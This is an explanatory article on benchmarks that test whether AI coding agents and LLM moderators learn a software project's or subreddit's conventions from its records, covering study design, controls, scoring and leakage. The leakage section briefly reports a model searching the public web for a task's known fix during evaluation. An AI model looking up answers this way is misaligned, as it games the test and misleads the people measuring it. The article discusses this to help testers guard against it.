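# Testing whether AI agents can infer a community's conventions from its own records

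## What a community's conventions are and where they leave traces

Online forums and open software projects depend on contributions from people who mostly never meet. Each community develops conventions, which are the ways it expects contributors to act, whether written down or not. A newcomer learns some of them from a guide and the rest by reading old discussions, noticing what insiders reject and copying what is already there. AI agents now contribute too, most of all to software, and researchers have begun to test whether an agent can learn a community's conventions from the community's own records. These records, or artifacts, include guides, discussions of proposed changes, logs of what moderators removed, and the text and history of a project's code. A test gives the agent some of these records, sets it a task and scores whether the result matches what insiders would accept. The meaning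 of a good score depends on the test's design, because the agent may have worked out a convention, found it in a document or been given it in its instructions.

### Two patches that passed their tests

*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of agents that completed a programming task but did not meet the project's expectations. In each case the agent worked on a repository (a software project's files and their history) and produced a patch (a set of edits to those files).

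In one task, an agent running on the language model Qwen 3.5 Flash had to write a patch for Jinja, a Python library that fills in text templates, most often for web pages. The patch was meant to extend `groupby`, a function that sorts items into groups, so that it could ignore the difference between capital and small letters. The agent changed both the ordinary and asynchronous forms of the function, wrote new tests in two files and updated the built-in documentation, including the marker that notes a change of behaviour between versions. The patch passed all 171 functional checks, but it did not update the project's changelog. The task description had not mentioned the changelog, but Jinja's contribution guide includes the instruction "Add an entry in CHANGES.rst."

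The other patch was for Tiktoken, OpenAI's library for splitting text into tokens, the units that a language model processes. Tiktoken's core encoder cannot accept text that contains surrogates, which are codes meant to be used in pairs to represent one character, such as an emoji. Badly converted text sometimes contains unpaired surrogates. The Python code around the encoder therefore catches the error, repairs the text and tries again, and a comment beside it gives the reason. The task was to add a mode that encodes long text in overlapping windows. DeepSeek V4 Flash kept the repair step on the existing path, where the task description explicitly required it, but left it out of the new path. The patch passed all 18 functional checks, but the new mode will fail on text with unpaired surrogates, which the existing mode would repair.

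The repair step was partly documented. Tiktoken's changelog has an entry on the replacement of surrogates under version 0.3.3, and release 0.9.0 includes a public test of it. But both describe how existing functions behave, and neither requires new functions to make the repair. To learn that a new function needs it, a contributor has to notice the repair in the code and infer that anything else calling the same encoder will have the same problem.

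The Jinja and Tiktoken patches both achieved functional success, meaning they passed their tests, so both agents would have earned full marks under the usual way of scoring such work. The best-known example is *SWE-bench* (2023), a set of 2,294 problems from 12 Python projects, drawn from real issues (bug reports and feature requests) and the accompanying pull requests (proposed changes to a repository, submitted for review). The agent receives the issue and the code and edits the code. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) explains that the patch counts as a solution if it passes the test cases belonging to that issue. OpenAI later worked with the benchmark's makers on a revised version, SWE-bench Verified, because some tests were too specific and some issue descriptions too vague. The revision made the tests a fairer measure of the requested behaviour,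 but they still measure only that behaviour.

An agent's harness is the program around the language model that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. The study by He and colleagues used the same harness for every model. An agent's trajectory is the full record of what it read, ran and wrote during a task, and Anthropic's definition also includes the model's reasoning and intermediate results. Unlike the finished Jinja patch, the trajectory can show whether the agent opened the contribution guide and passed over the line about the changelog, or never opened the guide.

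### What makes something a convention

A convention is better distinguished from a functional requirement by its source than by whether tests can catch a violation. A functional requirement comes from the task, such as a request for grouping that ignores capitals, while a convention comes from the community and applies no matter who set the task or whether they mentioned it. Tests can't catch a missing changelog entry, since no program misbehaves without one, but they can catch violations of other conventions. A test could easily pass a stray surrogate to the new Tiktoken mode and show that it fails, and He and colleagues did catch the missing surrogate repair with a separate automated check.

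This line is not perfectly sharp, and a reader could fairly call the Tiktoken omission an ordinary bug. But another library might reasonably reject malformed text, so a contributor can learn only from Tiktoken's own practice that new code there should repair it.

A convention is also narrower than the rules of the platform that hosts the community. Reddit, the source of much of the research on forums, consists of more than a million communities called subreddits, whose names begin with "r/". Site-wide policies on content and harassment apply to all of them. Each subreddit can add its own rules, and its moderators, usually regulars of the community, remove posts and comments that break them. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (Ye, Sikka and colleagues, 2023) notes that r/askdocs allows medical advice while r/bodyweightfitness prohibits it. Reddit's site-wide policies are therefore not enough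 to determine whether a given piece of medical advice may stay up.

Local expectations seem to account for a good part of what moderators do. Ye and colleagues annotated a sample of comments by hand and found that about 72 per cent of the removed ones were not offensive, so moderation is not mainly a matter of spotting abuse. Not all of these inoffensive comments broke a local convention, because they include spam and self-promotion, which are unwelcome almost anywhere.

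The taste of a single reviewer is at the other extreme. Suppose that a maintainer, a person who decides which changes enter a software project, asks a contributor to rename a variable because she dislikes abbreviations. If her fellow maintainers accept abbreviations every week, her request applies to that one contribution, and the next contributor can learn very little from it. It starts to look like a convention when other people with standing in the project would raise the same objection. Insider judgement means these people's verdict on a contribution, and the example shows why relying on one insider is risky. A convention does not have to be unique to the community. Jinja's requirement that contributors format their code with a tool called Black is a convention of Jinja's, even though many other Python projects use Black too.

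A community's conventions may be written or unwritten. *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018) treats a rule as a formalised norm and a norm as an informal rule, with a fluid boundary between them. It reports that roughly half of all subreddits have no explicit rules. Even communities with written rules enforce unwritten ones. On r/AskReddit, a large question-and-answer forum, moderators remove comments that cite Wikipedia in support of an argument, although no written rule forbids it.

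Written rules leave a great deal out. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) looked for wording that predicts removal in particular subreddits. On r/Games, moderators had often removed comments critical of game companies, which a reader would hardly guess from general norms such as "Be civil" or a ban on low-quality comments. On r/fantasyfootball, phrases like "should I use" predicted removal. A written rule against separate threads about one's own team is a plausible source, but the researchers could not confirm the link because their data did not show whether a comment was in a thread where such questions are welcome.

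Jinja's changelog convention is also only partly written down. The guide requires an entry, and its next sentence is "Use the same style as other entries," but it doesn't describe that style. Jinja's published changelog contains an entry about a `case_sensitive` option for `groupby`, apparently the feature that the agent built. The entry explains to users that grouping now ignores capitalization by default, and it ends with a reference number, as neighbouring entries do. A contributor learns that pattern by reading old entries. Whether a convention is written is therefore partly a matter of degree, because a guide can state the main requirement and leave the details unwritten.

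He and colleagues handle this by grading conventions according to their support. A convention is "required" if the project demands it or enforces it through configuration, "recommended" if the project explicitly advises it, and "observed" if it rests on a pattern in the source code. Jinja's changelog entry is "required", while Tiktoken's repair step is "observed" because a contributor can only infer it from how existing code behaves.

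### How widely a convention holds

Conventions also differ in how widely they apply. Chandrasekharan and colleagues distinguish three levels, based on about 2.8 million comments that moderators removed from 100 subreddits between May 2016 and March 2017. They trained a separate classifier on each subreddit's removals and compared which comments the classifiers would remove.

- Macro norms hold in nearly all of the communities. The norm against personal attacks is one.
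- Meso norms hold across a group of communities. In a cluster of 18 subreddits that includes r/dataisbeautiful and r/explainlikeimfive, moderators remove replies that consist only of a meme.
- Micro norms belong to a single community. On r/askscience, a question-and-answer forum about science, moderators do not tolerate high-school science theories.

The study lists 8 macro norms, 21 meso norms and 15 micro norms. Their names deserve some caution, especially at the micro level, because three annotators from outside the communities read ten comments for each topic and wrote down the norm they thought the comments broke. The study illustrates the high-school science norm with a comment about leaving a car battery on a principal's front walk as a prank. A moderator of r/askscience could just as well have removed it as a personal anecdote, which the forum's rules also forbid.

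The level of a convention matters when testing an agent. A language model has been trained on enough of the internet to treat insults as unwelcome nearly everywhere, so if it agrees with moderators about insults, the tester learns almost nothing about whether it used the community's records. Agreement about school science on r/askscience would be much better evidence. The three levels come from Reddit alone, but software has a version of the same problem. The Jinja agent added tests along with its new code, but many projects do this, so it might well have done the same in any repository. It missed the changelog entry, which is probably a less universal requirement.

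### What each kind of record can show

A guide contains both demands and advice, which need to be kept apart. Jinja's guide lists four things to include in a patch: formatting by Black, tests that fail without the patch, updated documentation and the changelog entry. Its advice includes opening an issue for discussion before starting work on something that nobody has raised. Configuration files and automated workflows can also contain demands, in a form that a machine can enforce, as when a project runs a formatter on every change. These should be read narrowly, and He and colleagues do not accept a single occurrence in a workflow as proof of a duty across the whole repository. Even a clear guide shows only what somebody once decided to write, which may differ from what insiders now do.

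A review thread, the discussion attached to a pull request, records reviewers' objections. Reviewers comment on the proposed change, often on particular lines, and the contributor revises it or argues back. A maintainer who received the Jinja patch would presumably have asked for the missing changelog entry there. An objection is useful evidence because it ties a demand to a specific piece of work, and the revision that follows shows what satisfied the reviewer. But it comes from one person on one occasion and may only reflect that person's taste. The lack of an objection is even weaker evidence, because the reviewer may have approved, overlooked the point or decided to let it go.

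A moderation log records sanctions. Chandrasekharan and colleagues had to reconstruct theirs from public comments. They saved comments as they appeared, checked each one again after 24 hours, and kept those whose text Reddit had replaced with "[removed]", which indicates that a moderator rather than the author took the comment down. Such a log records what moderators rejected but seldom why. The annotators could not identify the norm behind 32 of the 100 topics they examined, and they suspected that classifier noise, missing context and their own unfamiliarity with the subreddits all contributed.

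Moderators often remove the replies to a removed comment along with it, so some replies are removed without being judged themselves. The study discarded more than a million comments for this reason. It also could not separate decisions by people from those of AutoModerator, a bot that many subreddits set up to act on word lists and similar triggers. A comment may have stayed up only because no moderator saw it, and a convention that nobody has broken leaves no trace in a log of removals.

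Existing code shows habits, but it takes some work to see how far a habit extends. Jinja's filters, the functions that transform values inside a template, are an example from He and colleagues. Both `first` and `random` return a special "undefined" value when they receive an empty list. The other filters that pick out one element, `last`, `min` and `max`, do the same, but not every filter that reduces a list to a single value does: `sum` returns its starting value, normally zero, and `join` returns an empty string. Someone who had read only `first` and `random` might miss this distinction. The five filters that share the habit provide fewer than five independent pieces of evidence for it, because `min` and `max` use the same helper function.

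Code also shows what people did, but not whether they would object if the next person did something different. A repeated pattern may be a convention, a leftover, or the habit of one programmer who wrote the whole file. This ambiguity makes the comment in Tiktoken very useful, because it gives a reason for the repair that also applies to new code.

A repository's commit history can show whether a habit persisted or died out. Each commit records one change, usually with a short message from its author. When Jinja's developers moved the asynchronous version of `first` into the same file as the ordinary one, it still returned an undefined value for empty input, which makes it less likely that the behaviour was an accident. He and colleagues allow commit history to support, qualify or cast doubt on a proposed convention, but not to settle the question alone, because the project may have since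 abandoned a practice that is common in its history.

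## Inferring a convention, finding it and being told it

To test whether an agent can learn a community's conventions from its records, a tester picks a time t and gives the agent artifacts that the community produced before t, along with a task that arose after t. The agent produces something that insiders could accept or reject, such as a patch or a forum answer. Someone with standing in the community, or an automated check in their place, gives a verdict that the agent never sees.

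A forum version of the test might use r/AskHistorians. *ComPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024), a study of how preferences differ between subreddits, notes that r/AskHistorians expects detailed academic answers with cited sources, while r/History gets similar questions but does not enforce such a rule. The tester could give the agent a year of r/AskHistorians threads and removals, then a question from the following month, and ask the moderators whether they would remove the agent's answer.

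The verdict on the agent's own work has to stay hidden, because an agent that could see it could keep revising until it passed, without learning anything about the community. The agent can see verdicts on earlier work, since rejected pull requests and removed comments are themselves artifacts. In *Learning to Commit*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an agent attempt 24 past changes to a company's or laboratory's internal repository. After each attempt, they showed it the change that the human experts had accepted, and the agent wrote down what it should have done. They then tested it on 7 later changes, giving it its notes, the task and the current code, but not the accepted change.

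### Three conditions

In the rule-supplied condition, the tester tells the agent the convention, for example by adding Jinja's sentence about the changelog to the task description. If the agent still leaves out the entry, it misread the sentence, could not carry it out or disregarded it, so the failure is not due to poor searching or inference.

In the rule-findable condition, the convention is written somewhere the agent can look, but the tester does not point to it, as in the Jinja task. An agent can therefore also fail by not finding the rule.

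In the rule-withheld condition, no document states the convention, so the agent has to infer it from examples. Tiktoken's repair step comes close to this. The agent may not notice the pattern, or it may notice it but wrongly conclude that it does not apply to new code.

An agent can infer a convention and still fail to apply it, so a low score in the withheld condition does not by itself show poor inference. The tester also has to run the same tasks with the rule supplied. The difference between the two scores is how much better inference could raise the withheld score. Similarly, the difference between the supplied and findable scores measures what the agent loses by not finding the rule, and the tester can check the trajectory to see whether the agent looked for it.

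Some published tests do not fit into a single condition. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) give the agent the address of a project's contributor documentation and tell it to look there, so it does not have to think of looking. In one condition of *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) add one sentence telling the agent that the repository has a policy on AI contributions, but not what it requires.

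He and colleagues, whose study included the Jinja and Tiktoken patches, report compliance separately for conventions that the task description does not state. These make up 670 of the study's 1,024 task-convention pairs. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied in about 52 per cent of them without extra guidance. Some of these conventions are in a contribution guide and others only show in the code, so the figure covers both finding conventions and inferring them.

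A fair test needs records that contain enough examples for a careful newcomer to work out the convention but never state it. A reviewer may have spelled out the rule years ago in a comment on an old pull request, in which case an agent with access to the review threads can simply find it. A rule that has left no trace in the records is also unsuitable, because an agent could follow it only by luck.

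Benchmark designers have a reason to avoid this condition. A test looks unfair if it fails a patch over a requirement missing from the task description, and the obvious remedy is to add the requirement. After enough additions, the task mostly measures whether the agent can follow a list, even though a competent developer would have met many of the requirements unprompted. For example, few developers writing a small version-control program need to be told that it shouldn't overwrite files outside the project's folder. Once the description includes that warning, the test can no longer show whether the agent would have thought of it.

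The complaint about fairness is reasonable when a requirement is arbitrary and the agent has no way to learn it. Nobody could guess that Jinja's changelog entries end with a reference number, but an agent that has the old entries can see that they do. The test is meant to measure whether the agent looks at them and draws that conclusion. If the task description stated the convention, the test would measure obedience instead. Even in the study by He and colleagues, the task description states the convention in about a third of the pairings. DeepSeek's compliance was about 66 per cent across all conventions but 52 per cent on the unstated ones, although the stated ones may also have been easier to meet.

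### Habits that already match

An agent's general habits may already match local custom, so a high score in the withheld condition does not show that the agent inferred the conventions either. Dang and colleagues turned the contributor documentation of 12 Python projects into 823 rules that a program can check. With one of the study's two harnesses, agents given only the address of the documentation followed 84.2 per cent of the applicable rules on language and framework style, and agents given the rules in a local file followed 85.9 per cent.

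The documentation can't explain much of the first figure, because the model received any of its text in only about one in eight of the study's runs with just an address. Dang and colleagues conclude that models satisfy such rules by default. A model may also have learned a particular community's conventions in training. Django, a widely used web framework, publishes its contributor documentation online, so a model trained on it might follow Django's conventions without looking at any records during the test.

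Two controls would help to separate these explanations. The first runs the same tasks with no artifacts, which shows how well the agent does from habit and memory alone. The second gives the agent a similar quantity of artifacts from another community. If those raise the score just as much, the improvement did not come from anything specific to the right community. The extra material may have reminded the agent that conventions matter, or shown it examples of careful work.

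Kumar and colleagues made both comparisons in a different setting. They trained language models on pairs of Reddit answers, one with more votes than the other, and put the subreddit's name before each question. Models given the right name produced answers that suited the community better than models given no name, while random names significantly lowered performance. However, the models had learned each community's preferences in training, and during the test the only information they had about the community was its name. Using the same controls for agents that read records therefore extends this design and is not yet an established protocol.

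In software, the no-artifacts control can never be complete, because an agent needs the existing code to change it, and that code is an artifact. The tester can take away the guide, the review threads and the history, but the code will still show some of the project's habits. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, both agents could read the current code, but only one had the notes from past changes. The difference between them measures what the notes add to the code, which could be small even if the agents learned a great deal from the code alone.

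### Conventions that pull in opposite directions

Conventions are most informative when two communities disagree on them. Dang and colleagues found that Django requires an issue number in commit messages, while Flask, another Python web framework, prohibits one.

Suppose that a tester writes matching pairs of tasks, one for each project, and that an agent ignores the records and includes an issue number with some fixed probability p. It will be right on the Django task with probability p and on the Flask task with probability 1 − p. Its average score is

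(p + (1 − p)) / 2 = 1/2,

so it will average 50 per cent whatever its habit is. An agent that follows each project's records could reach 100 per cent. If the tester counts a pair only when both answers are right, and the two attempts are independent, the agent that ignores the records succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is never more than 25 per cent.

By contrast, if both projects expect new tests with new code, an agent that adds tests 95 per cent of the time will score 95 per cent on both without reading anything.

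The 50 per cent figure assumes that the agent doesn't recognise the projects. A model that remembers Django's commit style could include the number there and omit it for Flask. Using less familiar projects would reduce this risk. A tester could also copy a project, reverse the convention in its guide and past commit messages, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

A convention that runs against common practice can also be informative without a matched partner. Django asks contributors to write commit subject lines in the past tense and end them with a full stop, whereas most projects prefer the imperative and no full stop. One agent in the study wrote a subject line that began "Fixed #29528 -- Made URLValidator reject invalid characters" and ended with a full stop. It probably didn't do this out of general habit, but it might have read the documentation, copied earlier commits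 or remembered Django's style, and the subject line alone doesn't show which.

It is unclear how common such distinctive conventions are. Dang and colleagues describe repository governance as strictly project-specific, partly because only 12 of their 823 rules closely resemble a rule in another project. But they compared wording, and two projects can word the same rule differently. The high default compliance with style rules suggests that many of the 823 are less distinctive than their wording implies. A tester who samples a rulebook at random will therefore probably include many conventions that provide little evidence of whether the agent learned from the records.

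### An invented example with forty cases

In a hypothetical test, an agent attempts 40 tasks, each of which tests one convention that no document states. It gets 22 right with no artifacts, 27 with the community's artifacts and 33 when the tester tells it the rule.

The agent got 27 of 40 cases right with the artifacts, or about 68 per cent, compared with 22 without them. Telling it the rule instead added 11 correct cases to that baseline, so the artifacts, which added 5, produced a little under half as much improvement. The agent still got 7 cases wrong after being told the rule, and better inference would not fix those. If another community's artifacts had produced 25 correct cases, only 2 of the 5 extra cases could be credited to the right community's records.

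These are net figures. The gain of 5 could mean that the artifacts corrected 5 cases and spoiled none, or that they corrected 8 and spoiled 3, so the tester should compare the results case by case. McNemar's test uses only the cases whose result changed. It gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if each change were equally likely to be for better or worse. With 5 corrected and none spoiled, the probability is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. With 8 corrected and 3 spoiled, it is about 0.23. Forty cases are too few to be confident about a gain of this size.

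The same problem arose with real data when He and colleagues gave agents a package of conventions that a separate system had extracted from the repository. With the package, DeepSeek produced 10 patches out of 121 that passed every functional test and every convention check, compared with 4 without it. The p-value from McNemar's test was 0.031 for this comparison alone, but 0.375 after correction for the study's 12 comparisons.

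### What the scores are shares of

The compliance rate is the share of applicable conventions that a contribution satisfies, but studies differ in how they combine contributions. He and colleagues calculate the rate for each task and then average the rates. Suppose an agent meets both conventions that apply to one task and 5 of the 10 that apply to another. Averaging the two rates gives 75 per cent, while pooling the conventions gives 7 out of 12, or 58 per cent. Either method is defensible, but figures from the two aren't comparable.

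The studies by He and colleagues and by Dang and colleagues also leave out conventions that their checks could not grade, which can remove many of them. In the code and quality category, Dang and colleagues' checkers graded only about 27 per cent of the applicable rules, because many of the others needed a type checker or a test run in the project's full environment.

A compliance rate can also reward an agent for doing less. Dang and colleagues give the example of a one-line commit with no pull-request text. Only 6 rules apply to it, and it satisfies all of them, for a perfect score. A fuller submission, with a longer commit message, a description and an entry in the release notes, is subject to 24 rules and satisfies 23, or 96 per cent. A maintainer would probably prefer the fuller submission, so the study also reports what share of a project's rules applied to the agent's work.

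Joint success is much stricter. It requires an agent to achieve functional success and meet every convention the study checks for the task, and the rate is calculated over all tasks. If ten conventions apply to a task and an agent has a 90 per cent chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, before accounting for any functional failures.

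Real conventions are unlikely to be independent, since an agent that never opens the guide may miss everything in it at once. With a 90 per cent compliance rate across ten conventions, an agent would meet all ten on 90 per cent of tasks if its misses all fell on the same tasks, but on none if every task had exactly one miss. The compliance rate therefore does not measure how often an agent meets all the conventions together.

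He and colleagues report that DeepSeek, without extra guidance, had a compliance rate of about 66 per cent but achieved joint success on only 4 of the 121 tasks (3.3 per cent). Each task had between eight and nine applicable conventions on average, and about 40 per cent of the patches failed the functional tests.

A third measure, compliance among functional successes, lets a tester set aside tasks that the agent could not do at all. The benchmark *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests each patch against one requirement adapted from a code review. It calculates this measure by dividing the number of patches that pass both the functional and the requirement tests by the number that pass the functional tests. Joint success is this figure multiplied by the functional success rate.

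When compliance is measured only among functional successes, the tasks counted depend on the agent's performance. If telling the agent a rule makes it fail more functional tests, the two conditions are scored on different sets of tasks, and compliance among the remaining successes can rise with little improvement overall. Giving GPT-5.4-mini the requirement in *SWE-Gate* raised compliance among functional successes by 13.5 percentage points, but raised the share of tasks with both functional success and compliance by only 3.3 points, because functional success fell by 9.9 points.

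### Keeping the answer out of the records

These scores mean little if the agent can look up the answer. Leakage happens when information from after t gets into the artifacts, or when the model already has it from training. The basic protection is a chronological split, in which everything the agent may learn from comes before everything the tester will score. Li and colleagues split a repository's commits at a cutoff, taking the practice changes from before it and the test changes from after it. *SWE-Time* (2026), which tests whether agents can find the commit that introduced a fault, likewise provides a repository's history only up to a cutoff.

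Li and colleagues write that their time-split design guarantees zero data leakage, but the split only keeps later changes out of the notes that the agent makes from past ones. The model could still have seen the later changes in training. The study relies on its repository being internal to prevent this, and a test on a public project would need tasks more recent than the model's training data. The task descriptions could also leak information, because a language model wrote them after reading the accepted changes. Its instructions were to leave out file paths, function names and solution strategies, so the protection depends on how well it followed them.

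Software poses a further problem because a copy of a repository normally includes its whole history. Even if a tester switches the copy to an older version, an agent can list the later commits with a single command. Yang and colleagues avoided this by building each workspace from an empty repository and adding only the base commit, which is the state of the project just before the fix, and the commits that led up to it. The agent could still study the project's past, and an automatic check confirmed that the fix was absent from all 257 workspaces.

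An agent with internet access can still search for the fix elsewhere. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, found that a model searched for it on the public web much more often than in the bundled history. Yang and colleagues left internet access on but inspected the trajectories and discarded any run that had retrieved the fix.

The tester has to filter discussions as well as code, using the date of each comment rather than the date of the thread, because a review thread may have begun before t and continued after it. The tester also has to remove the entire thread about the task's own pull request, since it may contain the maintainer's objection to the mistake that the test is meant to detect.

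The rules used for scoring must also have been in force at the time of the task. Yang and colleagues accepted a task only if the exact text of the rule was already in the project's policy file at the base commit. Dang and colleagues took their rules from documentation collected in August 2026 and applied them to tasks from SWE-bench Verified, whose issues date from 2023 or earlier. This mismatch does less harm in their study, because the agents had access to the rules or their address, but it would be a serious flaw in a test of inference. For example, 11 of the 12 projects now have rules about AI-assisted contributions, and an agent could not infer them from commits made years before they existed.

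## Moderating from written rules and from past removals

Forums produce many insider judgements, because each removal records a moderator's decision about a contribution. Researchers have used these decisions to test language models as moderators. Some studies give a model the forum's written rules and compare its decisions with the moderators', which puts them in the rule-supplied condition. Others leave out the rules and train a model on past removals, so it has to infer what the moderators object to. A few recent studies put past decisions in the model's prompt instead of training on them.

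### Judging comments against the written rules

Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023), in *Watch Your Language*, used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, to set up a separate moderator for each of 95 subreddits. For each subreddit, they took 500 comments that moderators had removed, from the set Chandrasekharan and colleagues collected in 2016 and 2017, and 500 that moderators had left up. The prompt contained the subreddit's name, its description and a numbered list of the rules that apply to comments. For each comment, the model had to output whether to remove it, which rules it broke and why.

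The model's median accuracy across subreddits, meaning how often it agreed with the moderators, was about 64 per cent. A coin toss would give 50. Its median precision was 83 per cent, so moderators had removed most of the comments it flagged. But its median recall was only 40 per cent, so it missed more than half of the removals. Adding Reddit's general etiquette guide to the prompt, or asking the model to think step by step, made little difference in the three subreddits where the researchers tried them.

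The results varied widely between communities. On r/movies the model reached 82 per cent accuracy and 95 per cent precision. On r/askscience it had 11 per cent recall, 87 per cent precision and a reported accuracy of 38.5 per cent, which the study describes as worse than a coin toss. That accuracy doesn't fit the other two figures. A model with 87 per cent precision flags far more removed comments than acceptable ones, so its accuracy on an evenly split sample must be above 50 per cent. With 11 per cent recall, it would be about 55 per cent. Either the scored sample was not evenly split or one of the numbers is wrong. The low recall is a problem in any case, because the model let through almost nine in ten of the comments that r/askscience's moderators had removed.

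A model may miss a removal because it misapplied a rule it was given, or because it didn't know enough science to see that a comment was wrong. The moderators may also have enforced something that was not on the list. The removals were about six years old when the researchers downloaded the rules from Reddit, and some subreddits had probably rewritten their rules since then. Giving the model the rules therefore isolates its ability to follow them only if the list covers what the moderators were enforcing at the time.

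In some forums the model's general habits seem to have outweighed the local context. On r/NSFW_GIF, a subreddit for sharing sexual images, 68 per cent of its errors were false alarms, compared with 13 per cent across all subreddits, often because it flagged sexual content that the forum allows. Of the rules that forbid something, the model cited 87 per cent at least once, compared with 77 per cent of those that tell people what to do and 71 per cent of those about formatting. Contributors need the last two kinds most, because they describe what a good post looks like.

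The researchers then used a more realistic sample from late 2023, in which the share of removed comments matched each forum's actual removal rate, about 2 per cent on average. Average recall fell from 43 to 29 per cent, and average precision fell from 83 to 6.2 per cent. Precision fell mostly because the new sample contained a much larger share of acceptable comments. If moderators removed 200 out of 10,000 comments, a model with 29 per cent recall would catch 58 of them. At 6.2 per cent precision, it would also flag about 880 of the 9,800 acceptable comments, or 9 per cent. The same calculation for the balanced sample also gives a false-alarm rate of about 9 per cent. The model's accuracy rose to 90 per cent, but a moderator who never removed anything would have scored 98 per cent.

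Some mistakes came from missing context. Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric reran 4,131 misjudged replies, adding the comment that each one was replying to. This corrected 35 per cent of the errors overall, with 40 per cent of false alarms corrected but only 6 per cent of missed removals. Because they reran only the errors, they could not tell how many correct decisions the added comment would have made wrong.

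In *Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2024) applied the written-rules design to Mastodon, a network of independently run servers that each set their own rules. They collected 50,800 posts from hundreds of servers and gave six small open models each post along with its server's rules. The models scored how well the post complied, with 5 as the highest score, and explained their scores. Mastodon does not give access to past moderation decisions, so the study could not compare these scores with actual removals. It instead measured how much the models agreed with one another. Agreement was low, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.25, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

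Thirty experts, including Mastodon server administrators, also assessed the models' work on 30 posts. For each post, they saw all six outputs without the models' names, chose the best and rated how well its score matched their own view. These ratings were typically above 4 out of 5, but they covered only the output that the expert had just picked as the best of six, whereas a server would have to choose one model in advance. The experts knew Mastodon in general but not necessarily the server that a post came from, so their approval is not insider judgement in the sense used here.

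La Cava and Tagarelli found that when a server's rules give little detail, such as a single rule stating "be good", models may recommend generally accepted good behaviour whether or not it suits the server. The servers with the lowest average scores tended to be communities centred on adult content. As with r/NSFW_GIF, these scores seem to reflect the models' own caution rather than the local rules.

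Newer models still do poorly when they have to name the broken rule. *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a multiple-choice question about which of a community's rules, if any, a comment breaks. The benchmark pairs each of 13,371 violations from 1,989 subreddits with a comment from the same discussion that counts as compliant, so a model that always answers "no rules broken" scores 50 per cent. GPT-5.2 scored 55 per cent from the comment alone and 57.7 per cent with the most helpful context, according to figures that Mazzoni and Failla (2026) reproduce from the original paper in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*. From the comment alone, it named the right rule for about 41 per cent of the violations and flagged about 31 per cent of the compliant comments as breaking a rule.

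These figures cannot be compared with GPT-3.5's accuracy on the older data, where the task was only to decide whether to remove a comment. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement between moderators, still uses that simpler task with GPT-5 Mini and Gemini Flash, and gives them the subreddit's name, description and rules.

### Learning the criteria from removals

Chandrasekharan and colleagues trained their subreddit classifiers only on comments that moderators had removed or left up, without giving them any rules. A classifier trained this way learns to use whatever distinguishes the removed comments from the others, whether that is an insult, a topic or a turn of phrase.

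The researchers then used each trained classifier in place of its forum's moderators to predict what 100 different communities would do with the same comment. The more classifiers would remove the comment, the more general the norm behind the removal probably is. But a classifier predicts only whether moderators would remove a comment, so the study needed annotators to name the norms. Kim and colleagues point out that the study did not check whether the norms the annotators named would predict removals.

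Some of the same researchers later built Crossmod, a tool that alerts a forum's moderators to comments that other forums would have removed. Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric report that, in Crossmod's evaluation, moderators would have removed 95 per cent of the flagged comments they had left up. This is useful for moderators, but the result mostly shows that forums share many norms. A tool that relies on other forums' decisions can't be expected to find norms that are specific to one forum.

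Another way to learn why comments were removed is to use the explanations that some moderators post when they remove them. *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (2021) built a dataset that pairs each removed comment with its conversation and the type of rule it broke. This approach is limited because, as Kim and colleagues note, only a few communities provide such explanations.

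Kim and colleagues wanted to extract criteria that a person could read, without needing moderators to explain their decisions. Their study, which found the pattern of removed criticism on r/Games, uses PAT (Partial Attention Transformer). For 97 subreddits, they combined removed comments from 2016 and 2017 with an equal number of ordinary comments, for a median of about 18,000 comments per subreddit. The ordinary comments came only from October and November 2016, while the removed comments covered ten months. A model could therefore learn to associate removal with events people discussed in the other months, although the study does not report that this happened.

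PAT cuts each training comment into two pieces at random. One piece is a run of consecutive words, and the other is the rest of the comment with a placeholder in the gap. If the comment is "You asked a stupid question", the pieces might be "a stupid" and "You asked [gap] question". BERT, a small language model from 2018, reads each piece separately and gives it one score for removal and one for keeping. PAT adds the two pieces' scores and converts the totals into probabilities:

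ŷ = softmax(PAT(t₁) + PAT(t₂)),

where t₁ and t₂ are the pieces and ŷ holds the probabilities of removal and of keeping. Training moves these towards what the moderators actually did. Since BERT never reads the pieces together, each piece's scores have to reflect its own contribution to the decision.

With two possible outcomes, adding scores has the same effect as multiplying odds. Suppose a phrase on its own has a removal probability of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) and the rest of the comment has a probability of 0.2 (odds of 1 to 4). The combined odds are 9 × 1/4 = 2.25, a probability of about 0.69. An offensive phrase in an otherwise harmless comment thus makes removal more likely but does not guarantee it.

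Once trained, PAT can predict the probability that a phrase by itself would be removed. To find phrases worth testing, the researchers sampled 1,000 comments from each of 60 subreddits, took the passages that scored highly and broke these into phrases of up to nine words. They then scored the most common phrases with every subreddit's model. The resulting table has a row for each subreddit and a column for each phrase, and shows where the same words are more or less likely to lead to removal.

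The table is useful only if PAT can predict removals. Kim and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen removed comment above a randomly chosen acceptable one, which is 0.5 by chance. PAT averaged 0.89 when it scored whole comments in two pieces, almost the same as an ordinary BERT classifier trained on each subreddit (0.90). It averaged 0.83 when it was limited to three words at a time, which is closer to how it scores phrases in the table.

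A single BERT classifier, trained on the combined removals of 60 subreddits without information about which forum each comment came from, had an AUC of 0.80. Most of what predicts removal is therefore common to many forums, and identifying the forum adds another 0.10. This comparison resembles the earlier control with another community's artifacts, except that the combined data also included many of the tested forums' own removals.

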